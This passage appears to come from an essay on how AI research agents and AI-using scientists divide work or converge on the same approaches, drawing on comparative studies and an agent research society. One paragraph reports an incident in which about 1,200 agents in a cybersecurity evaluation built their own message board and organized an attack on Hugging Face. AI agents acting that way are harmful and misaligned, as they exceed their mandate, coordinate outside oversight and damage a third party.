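The best evidence that copies of an AI model don't always converge comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who compared analyses by Codex and Claude Code with those of human teams. The agents had no forum and no memory of other runs. The large number of statistical models that Claude Code tried in each run is a misleading measure of how well a group divides its work, because 20 agents that each try roughly the same 53 models add little to one another's work. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared pairs of statistical models directly, by calculating what share of the methodological decisions found in either model appeared in both. The median share was about 0.45 for two models by human teams, about the same for two by Claude Code, and 0.70 for two by Codex. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs and practically never used the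 main alternative for yes-or-no outcomes.

By this measure, Claude Code's analyses were as varied as people's, while Codex's were much less varied. Both agents also rarely or never used some of the approaches people took. A quarter of the human teams used multilevel models, which treat countries and years as separate levels of the data, compared with one of the 20 Claude Code runs and none of the Codex runs. The two agents' analyses also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). A field that relied on both agents might therefore get less variety than one would expect from products of two different companies.

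This task may have favored variety more than the one Wen and colleagues set, because the agents had no score to raise and the question had no single accepted method of analysis. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent that saw another agent's high score had a good reason to work on the same method.

### Assigning directions to avoid repetition

Developers can also design the system that suggests ideas to promote variety. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered a language model that suggests one research direction to each member of a community. In a pilot study, they asked a small Claude model to suggest a direction for each of 24 AI researchers, based on the person's biography and publication titles. Two pairs of researchers received nearly identical directions. All four people worked in medical AI, and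 the model suggested that they study how to measure uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images.

In the main study, the model wrote five possible directions for each of 95 researchers and rated how well each direction suited its recipient, from 0 to 1. A program then assigned the directions one at a time. At each step it picked the researcher and direction with the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × (similarity to the closest direction already assigned).

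The penalty depends on what others are doing, and Scientific Thinker's training objective has no such term. Adding the penalty reduced the typical similarity between a researcher's direction and the closest one given to anybody else from 0.663 to 0.608. The average fit hardly changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. The model had written several suitable directions for each person, so the program could usually avoid a repeat by choosing one that was almost as good.

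The improvement is modest, and a language model judged how well the directions suited people. Xu and colleagues also asked 16 AI researchers to compare sets of directions, who more often preferred the sets produced with the penalty for variety and quality. But the other sets came from a simpler system that wrote only one direction per person, so the preference may partly reflect better descriptions of the researchers rather than the penalty.

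Xu and colleagues had a larger, more capable Claude model write the directions, but this did not solve the problem. The directions that seemed to suit people best became slightly more alike, with a similarity to the closest neighbor of 0.689, which the penalty reduced to 0.620. Larger communities also received more repetitive suggestions, as expected when everyone uses the same model.

Penalizing similarity doesn't necessarily produce the best division of labor, because the penalty discourages a second agent from joining an approach as much as a tenth. In the ten-agent example, the best division puts six agents on one approach. The penalty lowers an approach's value by at most about 0.2, so it wouldn't prevent agents from joining a much better one. But the 0.2 weight is a general setting that doesn't reflect how many agents a particular approach can use.

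### A research society without a matched comparison

Asaria and colleagues rely on institutions instead of a penalty: competition for grants, a panel of AI judges, and a mixture of mavericks, followers and skeptics. Their agents still converged on growing large models from smaller ones. This can't be attributed entirely to the agents, because the human in charge wrote each new call for proposals in response to the papers from earlier calls, so the calls narrowed along with the work. A later call that named no direction also drew proposals on unrelated topics.

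Some of the concentration produced useful checks. One laboratory reported that growing a model saved computing time, but it was unclear whether the saving remained once the time spent training the small model was included. Another laboratory, which had not taken part in the earlier work, proposed to rebuild the experiment from scratch and include that time. It found an advantage more than twice as large. Other laboratories tested the claim without exchanging messages, and they still disagree about it. A strict priority rule would have given these laboratories little reason to repeat the work, but here a proposal to test a claim could win a grant whether or not the claim held up.

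On average, the judge of boldness gave scores about 12 points lower, on a scale of 100, than the judges of method and value. If it gave every proposal 12 points less, the ranking and the grants would not change. The low scores matter more as a sign that few proposals were bold, even though some agents had instructions to take risks. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may just be too harsh, and suggest having a differently instructed judge score the same proposals again.

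Only a matched comparison can show whether the roles, grants or reviews improved the research. Asaria and colleagues plan to give the same calls and computing budget to a central planner and to a crowd of agents with no institutions. They cite one earlier experiment, with 16 agents, in which principal investigators, review panels and reputations led to more novel and better findings than independent agents produced on the same budget. That is encouraging, but 16 agents may not face the crowding that thousands would.

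Agents can also divide up work without institutions that people designed. Asaria and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation built a message board and used it to organize an attack on the company Hugging Face. Within days some agents were coordinating others, and the work had split into separate streams. But dividing a job into necessary parts is easier than dividing a community among rival approaches, because an agent that takes on a weaker approach has to accept that its work will probably come to nothing.

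### Human scientists who use AI

Human scientists who use AI also provide evidence about a shared source of judgment. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, analyzes 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on work.

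The proposed explanation for the decline in topics is that AI draws scientists toward areas with plenty of data, where it works best. In Kitcher's terms, AI tools make some approaches much more likely to succeed but help others less, and scientists who want credit move to the approaches that gain most. Some of this movement is desirable, since a community should put more people on an approach that has become more productive. The decline alone doesn't show how many scientists should have stayed in other areas.

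The comparison also can't show that AI caused the advantages. Ambitious scientists and those with large budgets may be more likely to adopt new tools, and they would probably have published more anyway. The papers come from several eras of AI, so for many of them scientists used specialized programs for analyzing data. Unlike with research agents, a person still chose the question.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favorable. It links AI use to greater novelty and more citations, both soon after publication and in the long term, though the benefits depend on how scientists use AI. Papers that adapted AI to the needs of a particular field did especially well at introducing new objects of study.

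The two findings are compatible, because individual papers can be novel even when the literature as a whole is narrow. If a thousand scientists all move to the same new topic, each of their papers may look unusual next to older work but closely resemble the others.
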